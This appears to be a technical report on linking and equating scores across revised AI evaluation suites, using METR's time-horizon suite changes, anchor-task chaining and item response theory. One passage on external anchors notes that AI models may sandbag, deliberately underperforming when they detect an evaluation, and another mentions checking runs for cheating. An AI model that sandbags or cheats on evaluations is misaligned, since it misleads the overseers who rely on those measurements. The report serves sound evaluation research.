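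How accurate a link must be depends on its use. In North Carolina, researchers gave 2,824 pupils questions from both the state mathematics test and NAEP. According to the National Research Council, the resulting link predicted statewide NAEP averages with only modest error. But it needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for predicting a single pupil's score. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) uses a general convention that a difference between two score conversions matters once it exceeds half a reported score point.

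Few links between AI suites are likely to be that precise, but many uses don't need that much precision. A link with an error of five points is good enough to show that a model is 30 points short of a warning level, but not whether the model gained three points on its predecessor. The practitioners' reply therefore holds only if the developer says how the converted score will be used.

### Repaired, reformatted and harder versions

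Suppose a developer finds that five of a suite's 40 tasks are impossible and removes them. No model ever solved them, so multiplying each old percentage by 40/35 gives exactly the percentage on the remaining tasks. This is close to Lord's case in which equating is unnecessary, because the working tasks are the same in both versions.

Errors that affect some models more than others are harder to correct for. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, had errors such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. On one question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Among the 11 models they compared, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth place to second after these questions were removed. Equating could not reproduce that change, because it always converts a higher score to a higher score and so keeps the models in the same order.

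Removing questions cannot explain all of DeepSeek-R1's rise from 80.9% to 94.6% either. Even if the model had failed every removed question, its score would have risen only to 88.7% (80.9 divided by 91.2). Either somebody also regraded the remaining answers or the figures contain a mistake. A developer that has stored its models' answers can avoid this confusion by regrading them all under the new rules, which puts every model on the new version without a statistical link. Without stored answers, a developer can at most predict the new scores, because the old ones partly measure how models format their answers.

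Replacing a multiple-choice biology test with an open-ended one changes the construct, since recognizing the right step in a protocol is different from writing the protocol. If each question has four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing, so low scores on the old test provide little information. The developer could give both tests to the same models and then publish a concordance or a prediction, depending on how strongly the scores correlate.

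That correlation will probably be misleadingly high. If the models span several generations, the later ones do better on almost everything, so even tests of quite different abilities will correlate highly. A more informative check would be whether the two tests correlate among models of similar general ability.

A developer who makes a suite much harder because the old one was saturated cannot equate scores across the two versions. Cook and Eignor say that equating methods can handle minor differences in difficulty, but that none works adequately for tests that differ markedly. The closest school practice is vertical scaling, a kind of calibration that puts tests for different grades on one scale, often by giving neighbouring grades some of the same questions. The scores are not interchangeable, and the amount of growth they show can depend on the method. Moses quotes a description of such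 a scale as a "ruler that bends". On several scales from the 1980s, the scores of pupils in higher grades bunched together, and researchers never established why. If progress in hacking seems to slow after a suite becomes harder, the linking method could be the cause.

Even calibration fails if every model tested on the new version scored nearly 100% on the old one. Tiny differences in old scores would then become huge after conversion, as in the example of the easy and hard suites. In that case, the developer should declare a series break, a point where scores before and after are not comparable.

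### Three ways to collect the data

In the single-group design, the same people take both forms. Kolen gives the example of a 100-question test on which a large group averages 72 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2, so Form 2 is five points easier. People may get tired or improve with practice, so examiners usually have half of them take Form 2 first.

In the equivalent-groups design, examiners hand out the two forms alternately, which gives them two groups of about the same ability. Averages of 72 and 77 would again mean that Form 2 is five points easier. But examiners need more pupils to measure the difference equally well, because they can no longer compare each pupil's scores on the two forms.

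When groups differ in ability, equating requires the design called nonequivalent groups with an anchor test. Suppose the averages are still 72 and 77, but the group that took Form 2 got 75% of the anchor questions right and the other group 65%. The Form 2 group is ten points ahead on these shared questions but only five points ahead on the whole test, so Form 2 seems to be about five points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and says that an actual equating method might even lead to the opposite conclusion. Benton and Carroll consider the problem largely solved for equivalent groups but much less clear for groups that differ.

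When test forms share no questions, Vařejková and colleagues use background information such as the type of school and the score on another test. In their simulations, the results were biased if the two groups of test-takers had taken different forms of that other test and those forms had not been equated. AI evaluators who used general benchmark scores as background information would run the same risk, because those benchmarks change too.

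### When the test-takers are AI models

There are too few AI models to form equivalent groups. Suppose a developer has eight models whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and randomly assigns four to each version of an evaluation. The average abilities of the two groups would typically differ by about 11 points by chance. With 2,000 pupils in each group and the same standard deviation, they would typically differ by about half a point.

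The single-group design is hard to arrange in schools because it doubles the testing time, but it suits AI models well. A model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't benefit from practice if each run starts without any memory of earlier ones. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, so testers can run the same model on a new version of the evaluation a year later if the developer has kept it available.

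Testers can also run a model 20 times on each version and average the results to get close to its true average on those tasks. Examiners can only estimate a pupil's true average with a statistical model. With repeated runs, testers can also check first- and second-order equity directly by comparing the average and spread of each model's scores on the two versions after conversion.

Repeated runs do not make up for having few models. Twenty runs of Opus 5 would show precisely how a change in the evaluation's version affected Opus 5, but not how it would affect a model from another company. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 test-takers per question to fit its IRT model, and those people were largely unrelated. AI models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses. If the errors of AI models are as systematic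 as Jo and Wilson argue, shared errors will not average out when testers add more models from the same family. Six models from two companies may provide little more information than two independent test-takers about how a new developer's model would respond to a change of version.

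## Linking through models that took both versions

A developer that can still run its older models can link two versions of a suite by testing the same models on both. It chooses models whose scores cover the range it wants to convert, runs them on both versions with the same harness, and fits a formula to the pairs of scores. It then checks the formula on models it left out of the fit.

The common models' range of ability matters at least as much as their number. If they all score between 40% and 50%, the developer can see how the version change affected scores in that range but has to guess how it affected scores around 80%. Models that solve nearly everything or nearly nothing on one version don't help much. At least one common model should be close in ability to the newest model, because people will mostly compare the newest model's score with earlier ones. The newest model can itself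 be a common model unless the old version is saturated.

If the developer changes the harness along with the tasks, the formula will mix the effects of both changes. Keeping the harness the same also saves money, because the developer can reuse stored results for every task that didn't change. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that it launches six runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

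If only a handful of models took both versions, a developer has too few to set several aside for the final check. It can instead leave out one model at a time, fit the formula to the rest, and see how well the formula predicts the left-out model's score.

### Three conversion formulas

Suppose the common models have scores *x* on the old version and *y* on the new one, with averages x̄ and ȳ and standard deviations *s<sub>x</sub>* and *s<sub>y</sub>*. Mean conversion adds the same number of points to every score:

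$$y = x + (\bar{y} - \bar{x})$$

Linear conversion also adjusts for a difference in spread:

$$y = \bar{y} + \frac{s_y}{s_x}(x - \bar{x})$$

The odds transform applies the linear formula to the logarithms of the odds instead of to the percentages. Write *u* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *v* = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), with scores as fractions between 0 and 1. Then

$$v = \bar{v} + \frac{s_v}{s_u}(u - \bar{u})$$

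and the converted score is *y* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>). If the two spreads are about equal, the developer can set their ratio to 1, which multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. All three formulas are symmetric, so solving them for *x* converts new scores back to the old version.

The choice of formula matters most near the ends of the scale. Here are invented scores for five models that took both the original version of a suite and a harder new one.

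| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| New version | 11% | 21% | 33% | 48% | 67% |

The common models average 50% on the old version and 36% on the new one. If another model scores 40% on the new version, mean and linear conversion both give 54% on the old one, and the odds transform gives 57%. If a much stronger model scores 90% on the new version, mean conversion gives 104% and linear conversion gives 108%, both impossible. The new version roughly halved each common model's odds, so the odds transform doubles the strong model's odds from 9 to 18, which gives 95%.

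Halving the odds is correct if every task becomes harder by the same amount, on the log-odds scale, for every model. Real revisions are less uniform, so the odds transform is an approximation too, but it can't produce a score above 100%. On a multiple-choice test, the developer should first subtract the share that a model would get by guessing.

Mean conversion and the odds transform with a fixed ratio can both work with a single common model. Estimating a ratio of spreads takes at least two, and preferably many more, because one unusual model can change the ratio a lot. A developer with three common models of similar ability will probably do better with a constant. If its models cover a wide range, it should check whether the change in score grows or shrinks as ability rises.

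School examiners often use a more flexible method, equipercentile conversion. Like most concordances, it matches each score on one version to the score on the other that the same share of test-takers fall below. The method can follow a curve of any shape, but it needs enough test-takers to estimate those shares. With 14 models drawn at random, the share below a score near the middle has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 400 models, and nobody has 400 suitable models to run on both versions of a hacking suite. The method also can't convert the score of a new model that beats every common model, since 100% of them score below it.

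### METR's change of suite in January 2026

METR has published one of the best examples of common-model data. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced to express AI progress in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR runs the model on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

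In January 2026 METR replaced the suite behind this measure, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old ones had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured on the old suite, and its announcement gives both estimates for seven of them.

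METR did not publish a conversion formula. The link in the last two columns of this table is this report's own calculation from the seven printed pairs. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change | Linked from old suite | Linked, with this model left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
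| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 55 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 96 | 95 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 107 | 104 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 174 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 446 | 539 |

The link uses the linear formula on the natural logarithms of the horizons. Logarithms suit this measure because horizons differ by factors, from a few minutes to several hours, and because METR's own curve uses the logarithm of task length. The logarithms of the old estimates average 3.92 with a standard deviation of 1.47, and those of the new ones average 3.88 with a standard deviation of 1.86. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.27, so the link is

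$$\ln T_{\text{new}} = 3.88 + 1.27\,(\ln T_{\text{old}} - 3.92)$$

The two scales agree at about 58 minutes. Below that the link shortens horizons, and above it the link lengthens them. The same formula can therefore be written as

$$T_{\text{new}} = 58 \times \left(\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{58}\right)^{1.27}$$

with both horizons in minutes. A regression would have given almost the same slope here, 1.26, because the two sets of logarithms have a correlation of 0.99.

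### How the link changes the trend

METR's best-known result is the doubling time, the number of days the best models' horizon takes to double. If horizons on the old suite double every *D* days, their logarithm rises by ln 2 every *D* days. The link multiplies differences between logarithms by 1.27, so on the new suite the logarithm rises by 1.27 × ln 2 in *D* days, and the doubling time is *D*/1.27.

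On the old suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023. Dividing that by the ratio of 1.27 gives 130 days, close to METR's own estimate of 131 days from the new suite. The match is partly luck, because METR fitted its two trends to somewhat different sets of models. Leaving one model at a time out of the link gives ratios from 1.19 to 1.34, and implied doubling times from 139 to 123 days.

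Mean conversion would have hidden this change. Across the seven models, the logarithm of the horizon fell by an average of only 0.04, a drop of about 4% in the horizon itself. Applying that correction to every old estimate would have made the new suite look hardly different and left the doubling time at 165 days. The large falls for the two GPT-4 versions and the rises for the other five models nearly cancel in the average, but both make the trend steeper.

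METR described progress as 20% more rapid on the new suite. The doubling time is about 20% shorter (131 days rather than 165), but the growth rate is 26% higher. Over a year, horizons would grow 6.9-fold rather than 4.6-fold. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, treats the faster estimate of progress as the most relevant news in the update. The estimate is important for anyone extending the trend, but the models had not changed, so it is not evidence that developers had sped up in the meantime.

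The new doubling time is inside METR's 95% confidence interval for the old one (129 to 211 days), but this doesn't show that the change is noise. METR points out that the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Without a fixed specification, the two suites don't meet the conditions for equating. METR acknowledges that the quantity it measures changed slightly, but it considers the new suite better and accepts the change.

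### How far to trust a link from seven models

For models left out of the fit, the link predicts horizons much better in the middle of the range than at the ends. Its predictions for the four middle models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, are between 6% and 23% too short. It predicts 539 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is nearly 70% too long, and its prediction for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is more than 75% too long. Some of the error at the ends is unavoidable, since leaving out Opus 4.5 means extending the line to twice the longest remaining horizon.

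GPT-4o, an eighth model, provides a fairer test of the link. METR's announcement reports its results in a separate comparison of harnesses. Its horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old suite with the old harness, which the link converts to 5.6 minutes. METR measured about 5 minutes on the new suite with the new harness.

The two GPT-4 versions account for most of the stretch. If METR had rerun only the five models from 2025, the ratio of standard deviations would have been 1.06, and the link would have implied a doubling time of 156 days instead of 130. All five gained, by 23% on average, but their gains don't rise steadily with ability, as Opus 4.5 gained less than GPT-5. A developer that keeps only its latest models for linking could likewise miss a change in trend.

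A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In the refitted results, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and the relation is close to a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

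Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in the flat region. If tasks of 3 minutes and 10 minutes are almost equally hard for a model, solving a few more or fewer of them can change its estimated horizon a lot. The 57% fall may therefore reflect a fairly small change in how many tasks the November 2023 version solved. None of the seven common models has an old horizon between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so their data can't reveal a bend there. METR put the data for both suites in a public repository, and a more careful link would use all the re-estimated models.

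Horizons also depend on estimates of how long people need for each task. METR revised these estimates for 26 of the 53 updated tasks, and only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have times from people who completed them. If every human time were too short by the same factor, every horizon would be too short by that factor and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

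An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it stretches the scale in the same way the change of suite did. ErnestScribbler mentions that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could produce such an error by making those tasks look shorter than they are. Nobody outside METR has the data to test this.

Despite these doubts, the link is useful for filling gaps. When METR announced the new suite, it had only an estimate from the old suite for xAI's Grok 4, which was 109 minutes. The link converts this to 129 minutes. That is probably a little low, because the link underestimated each common model in this range when that model was left out of the calculation. All seven common models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the conversion assumes that the new tasks affected xAI's model in the same way.

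### Separating the harness from the tasks

When METR changed its tasks, it also changed its harness from Vivaria, which it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Comparing old and new estimates therefore gives the combined effect of both changes. To separate them, METR ran five models on the old tasks with each harness, and three of those models on the new tasks with each. The three models have horizons for all four combinations of tasks and harness, shown here in minutes.

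| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither change made much difference. The two effects are harder to separate for o3. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised it by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. The total rise in this table is 27%, and the share attributed to the harness depends on which change is counted first. Part of the variation is chance, since each figure comes from a separate set of runs.

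When METR changed only the harness, the time horizons of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, rose from 122 minutes to 164 and fell from 289 to 270, respectively. The confidence intervals around these horizons are very wide, but they mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. Both harnesses had the same tasks, so METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates.

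That conclusion seems right for recent models but less certain for weak ones. Applying the linear formula to the five harness pairs gives a ratio of standard deviations of 1.14, which would be about half of the total stretch. Almost all of that comes from GPT-4o, and without that model the ratio is 1.01. But when METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, its horizon still fell by 35%, so the new tasks clearly lowered the estimates of some early models independently of the harness.

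A developer that has to change both tasks and harness can copy METR's design with modest effort. It runs a few models of different strength on both the old and new tasks with the new harness. Comparing the two harnesses on the old tasks gives the effect of the harness, and comparing the old and new tasks on the new harness gives the effect of the tasks. If the developer also runs the new tasks on the old harness, it can check whether the two effects depend on each other, as they seem to for o3.

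### Models that nobody can run again

METR gave three reasons for leaving out 19 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others had been far behind the best models when they came out, so including them would hardly affect the trend.

To keep a series going back to 2019, METR built a hybrid trend that uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new estimates for later models. The trend's doubling time is 196 days, the same as on the old suite, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

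The hybrid trend assumes that the three oldest models would have had the same horizons on the new suite as on the old one. Any change the new suite would have made to their horizons appears instead as a difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Since the GPT-4 estimates fell and the GPT-3.5 estimate did not change, the gap between them looks smaller than before. METR marks the three points in its chart as old estimates, so readers can see where the old estimates meet the new ones.

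For GPT-2 and GPT-3, METR's assumption of no change is more plausible than extending the seven-model link in a straight line to their old scores. The link would turn an old horizon of 6 seconds into about 1 second, and the doubling time since 2019 would drop from 196 days to 154. But the weakest model that took both versions had an old horizon of 5.4 minutes, and there is no evidence that the stretch continues below that. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, a collection that METR had already used for its longer tasks, and none came from the separate set of very short tasks on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had succeeded.

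METR could include two other models, the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview, only because it ran them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. Their new-suite estimates therefore come from the old harness. The GPT-4 run is especially valuable because it is one of the two points that show the change in trend.

An outside evaluator can follow this example by running a model on a draft of the next version of the evaluation as soon as the model's developer announces a withdrawal date. Even if the evaluator later changes some of the draft tasks, it will have results on the rest. It should also record which release of the model it tested. The two GPT-4 releases are only eight months apart, but the horizon fell by 35% for one and 57% for the other.

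Developers have an easier job because they can keep the weights of their own models. They also need to keep software that can run those models, as METR's trouble with GPT-2 and GPT-3 illustrates. Storing a few models of different strength, with a working harness for each, would cost little compared with training a new model.

### The correction of March 2026

On March 3, METR changed its estimates again, this time without running any model. It had found a mistake in the way it fitted the curve of success against task length. In the notation of METR's explanation, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

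$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR should have chosen the values of *h* and β that best fit the results. Its software also subtracted a penalty proportional to β<sup>2</sup>, which made all the curves a little too shallow.

The effect depends on how strong the model is. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks has odds of 9 to 1 at that length, so with β = 1 its 50% horizon is 9 hours. If a penalty pushes β down to 0.9 and the curve still passes through 90% at one hour, the horizon becomes 11.5 hours. For a weak model that completes only 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. The penalty therefore stretched the scale in both directions. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected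 earlier models less.

METR did not need a statistical link because it had stored every result and could refit every curve. But the corrected estimates are still called Time Horizon 1.1. Since a version includes its scoring rules, that name covers two versions, and the January figures in the table above belong to the earlier one. Comparing Opus 4.5's 320 minutes from the January announcement with another model's corrected estimate will understate the progress between the two models.

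METR's explanation also shows that horizon estimates become fragile when they approach the length of a suite's longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest task in the suite takes people less than 30 hours. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Better results lowered the horizon because the formula assigns almost no probability to failure on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower and move the point where it crosses 50% to a greater length.

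Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours. The horizons of most other recent models changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's larger drop came almost entirely from a few machine learning tasks on which it did unusually well. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them.

Such a model makes a poor common model, even though it is closest in ability to the next release. Its horizon on the old suite depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve, and linking through it would add that uncertainty to the scores of every later strong model. Opus 4.5 was in a similar position in January. On the old suite, the upper end of its confidence interval was 4.4 times its estimate, compared with 2.3 times on the new suite, which had more long tasks. Its surprisingly small gain of 11% may therefore mean the old estimate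 was too high.

METR also tested other curves by using them to predict results on held-out families of related tasks. A curve with the same β for every model predicted best. Switching to it would change the scoring rule again, but METR could also apply this rule to every model with stored results.

### When the new version is much harder

By May 2026 the suite was running out of difficult tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its series, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's next update, released in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more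 open-ended ones.

When a new suite adds longer tasks, the best common models for linking are those that have reliable horizons on the earlier suite and can also complete some of the new tasks. Models with horizons of a few hours on the earlier suite would probably work, but those above 16 hours have no reliable earlier score to link from.

The open-ended tasks differ from the others because they require judgement as well as technical skill. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Adding these tasks to the same score would change what it measures, so a separate series would be easier to interpret. A task that no model succeeds at, such as designing evaluations, can't help link scores yet, because the strongest and weakest models have the same result.

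Old models often score zero on a whole suite when its developer replaces easy tasks with very hard ones. The log-odds transform then fails, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common repair is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. A model that fails all 40 tasks in one trial each then has log odds of −4.4. If the developer runs eight trials per task and the model fails all 320, the repaired log odds are −6.5. The model solved nothing both times, but in a link it would look much weaker the second time because the developer ran more trials.

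The zero is better treated as an upper limit on the model's success rate. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, a model that solved none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, with 95% confidence. If it scored 30% on the old version, its odds of success have fallen by a factor of at least 5.5. This result can rule out a link that only halves those odds, but it can't help choose between one that divides them by 10 and one that divides them by 100.

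A developer can avoid this problem by keeping some easier tasks in the new version, so that older models still solve a few of them. It can also link scores through an intermediate version. If the oldest models score in a useful range on versions 1 and 2, and newer models do so on versions 2 and 3, the developer can convert scores from version 1 to version 2 and then to version 3, although each conversion adds error. If no models score in a useful range on the versions before and after a revision, the developer can't link the scores this way and should report a series break.

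## Linking through tasks kept in both versions

A developer can link two versions of an evaluation that share tasks, even if it can no longer run its old models. It already has the old models' results on these anchor tasks, and it gets the new models' results from the normal evaluation. The link assumes that the anchor tasks are still as hard as they were for a model of the same capability. This assumption can fail even if nobody edits a task, for example because its solution has leaked into training data.

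### Comparing models on the shared tasks alone

The simplest way to use anchor tasks is to compare models on those tasks alone. In the earlier example of a suite that went from 40 tasks to 45, model A solved 23 of the 35 shared tasks and model B solved 24, so B is ahead by 2.9 percentage points. This comparison needs no statistical model, and changes to the rest of the suite can't affect it. It may be the best evidence available for a question about only two models.

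Comparing models only on the shared tasks discards A's results on the five removed tasks and B's results on the ten new ones. Losing the new tasks matters more, because developers mostly add tasks that are hard for current models, and results on those tasks are the most informative about stronger models. If A and B had both solved all 35 shared tasks, they would tie however well B did on the new ones.

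These comparisons also don't form a consistent series across many versions. If a developer replaces a random fifth of its 40 tasks at each revision, only about 13 of the original tasks remain after five revisions. The developer could instead compare only neighbouring versions, but then each gain would be measured on a different set of tasks. A ten-point gain on easy tasks is not the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on hard ones, so adding the two doesn't mean much.

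### Chaining through the anchor score

Chained linking uses all the tasks. The old models' results show which scores on the old version correspond to which scores on the anchor tasks, and the new models' results show the same for the new version. A developer can therefore convert a score on the new version to an anchor score, and then convert that to a score on the old version.

Here are invented results for two groups of models.

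| | Full version | Anchor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old models (old version) | average 50%, standard deviation 15 | average 55%, standard deviation 18 |
| New models (new version) | average 60%, standard deviation 12 | average 70%, standard deviation 16 |

Suppose a new model scores 66% on the new version. That is half a standard deviation above the new models' average, which corresponds to 70 + 0.5 × 16 = 78% on the anchor tasks. Among the old models, 78% on the anchor tasks is 1.28 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 50 + 1.28 × 15 = 69% on the old version. The converted score is higher than the original because the new version is harder, as shown by the new models' average lead of 15 points on the anchor tasks but only 10 points when each group is scored on its own full version.

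Each step applies the linear conversion from the previous section and assumes that the other group of models would have given the same conversion. The main alternative to chaining is poststratification, which uses regression on the anchor score to estimate how each group would have done on the version it didn't take. The two methods agree if anchor scores correlate perfectly with full scores, or if both groups have the same distribution of anchor scores. Otherwise, Moses reports that poststratification has less overall error when the groups are similar and chaining has less when they are not. New AI models are usually much stronger than old ones, so chaining is the better default.

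The anchor tasks don't have to count towards the published score. A developer could keep a separate set of tasks secret and run it on every model. Examiners call a separate set like this an external anchor, and they have to disguise its questions because pupils who recognize them may not try as hard. AI models might cause a similar problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that they may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when they detect an evaluation. The link would be biased if models sandbagged on only the suite or only the anchor.

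### Item response theory

Chaining needs several models in each group to estimate the averages and spreads, and it treats all anchor tasks alike. Item response theory (IRT) works with single tasks. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

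$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher. The units are log-odds, also called logits, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each task, which describes how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones:

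$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If one AI model is half a unit below a task's difficulty and another is half a unit above it, their chances of success are 27% and 73% when the task's discrimination is 2, but 44% and 56% when it is 0.5. The result on the less discriminating task is therefore much weaker evidence of which AI model is stronger. For multiple-choice tests, a three-parameter model also allows for guessing.

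Either statistical model uses a table of results with one row for each AI model and one column for each task, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) call a response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. After a revision, this matrix has gaps because old models have no results on the new tasks and new models have none on the removed ones. Plain averages of the available results can then be misleading. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that they can fail badly when many results are missing and tasks differ in difficulty. IRT can account for the difficulty of the tasks each model attempted.

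Choosing the two-parameter model also makes an AI model's estimated ability depend on which tasks it solves, not just how many. Under the Rasch model, two AI models that solve the same number of tasks on the same test have the same estimated ability. Jo and Wilson point out that their estimates can differ under the two-parameter model, because tasks with higher discrimination count for more. Suppose three tasks have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. An AI model that solves the first two gets a weighted total of 1.5, and one that solves the last two gets 3, so the second has a higher estimated ability even though both solved two tasks. A developer that publishes both percentages and abilities should expect the two measures to rank some models differently.

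### Why separate calibrations have different scales

Estimating difficulties and abilities from a set of results is called calibration, which is different from the kind of link that is also called calibration. The results alone do not determine where zero is on the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted success rate stays the same. In the two-parameter model, the results do not determine the unit either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves every prediction unchanged.

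The software therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit. It commonly sets the average ability of the test-takers to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. Some tools use softer assumptions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits its model with py-irt, which starts from the assumption that task difficulties have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Calibrating each version separately can hide all the progress between two groups of models. If a developer calibrates the old version with its old models and the new version with its new ones, and sets the average ability to 0 both times, the two groups will look equally able. Briggs demonstrates this in *IRT Equating using mirt* with simulated results from two groups of 500 test-takers. Each group took a 20-question form, and 10 of the questions were on both forms. The true abilities averaged 0 in one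 group and 0.5 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8, but separate calibrations gave both groups an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### From the new scale to the old one

Two separate calibrations should differ only in origin and unit, apart from estimation error, as long as the IRT model fits. A straight line is then enough to convert abilities, and the same line converts difficulties:

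$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B \qquad b_{\text{old}} = A\,b_{\text{new}} + B \qquad a_{\text{old}} = \frac{a_{\text{new}}}{A}$$

The anchor tasks have estimates on both scales, which a developer can use to find *A* and *B*. The mean-sigma method takes *A* from the spread of the anchor difficulties, and the mean-mean method takes it from the average discriminations:

$$A_{\text{mean-sigma}} = \frac{s(b_{\text{old}})}{s(b_{\text{new}})} \qquad A_{\text{mean-mean}} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{new}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{old}}}$$

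Both methods then choose *B* so that the average anchor difficulties match:

$$B = \bar{b}_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar{b}_{\text{new}}$$

If the developer uses the Rasch model for both versions, every discrimination is 1, so *A* is 1 and only the shift *B* has to be estimated. Here is an example with five anchor tasks.

| Anchor task | Difficulty, old calibration | Difficulty, new calibration | Difference |
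|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Every task looks 0.6 easier in the new calibration. The tasks haven't changed, so the difference comes from where each calibration sets zero. To convert a new ability to the old scale, the developer adds 0.6, so 0.5 on the new scale becomes 1.1 on the old one. If both calibrations set the average ability to 0, the shift also measures progress, because the new models are then on average 0.6 above the old ones and their odds of solving any given task are about 1.8 times as high.

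Skipping the conversion would make the new model look much weaker than it is. Its ability of 0.5 on the new scale converts to 1.1 on the old scale, which means it should solve about 64% of these five tasks. Someone who read the 0.5 as an old-scale ability would expect it to solve only about 52%, and would wrongly rank it below an old model at 0.8.

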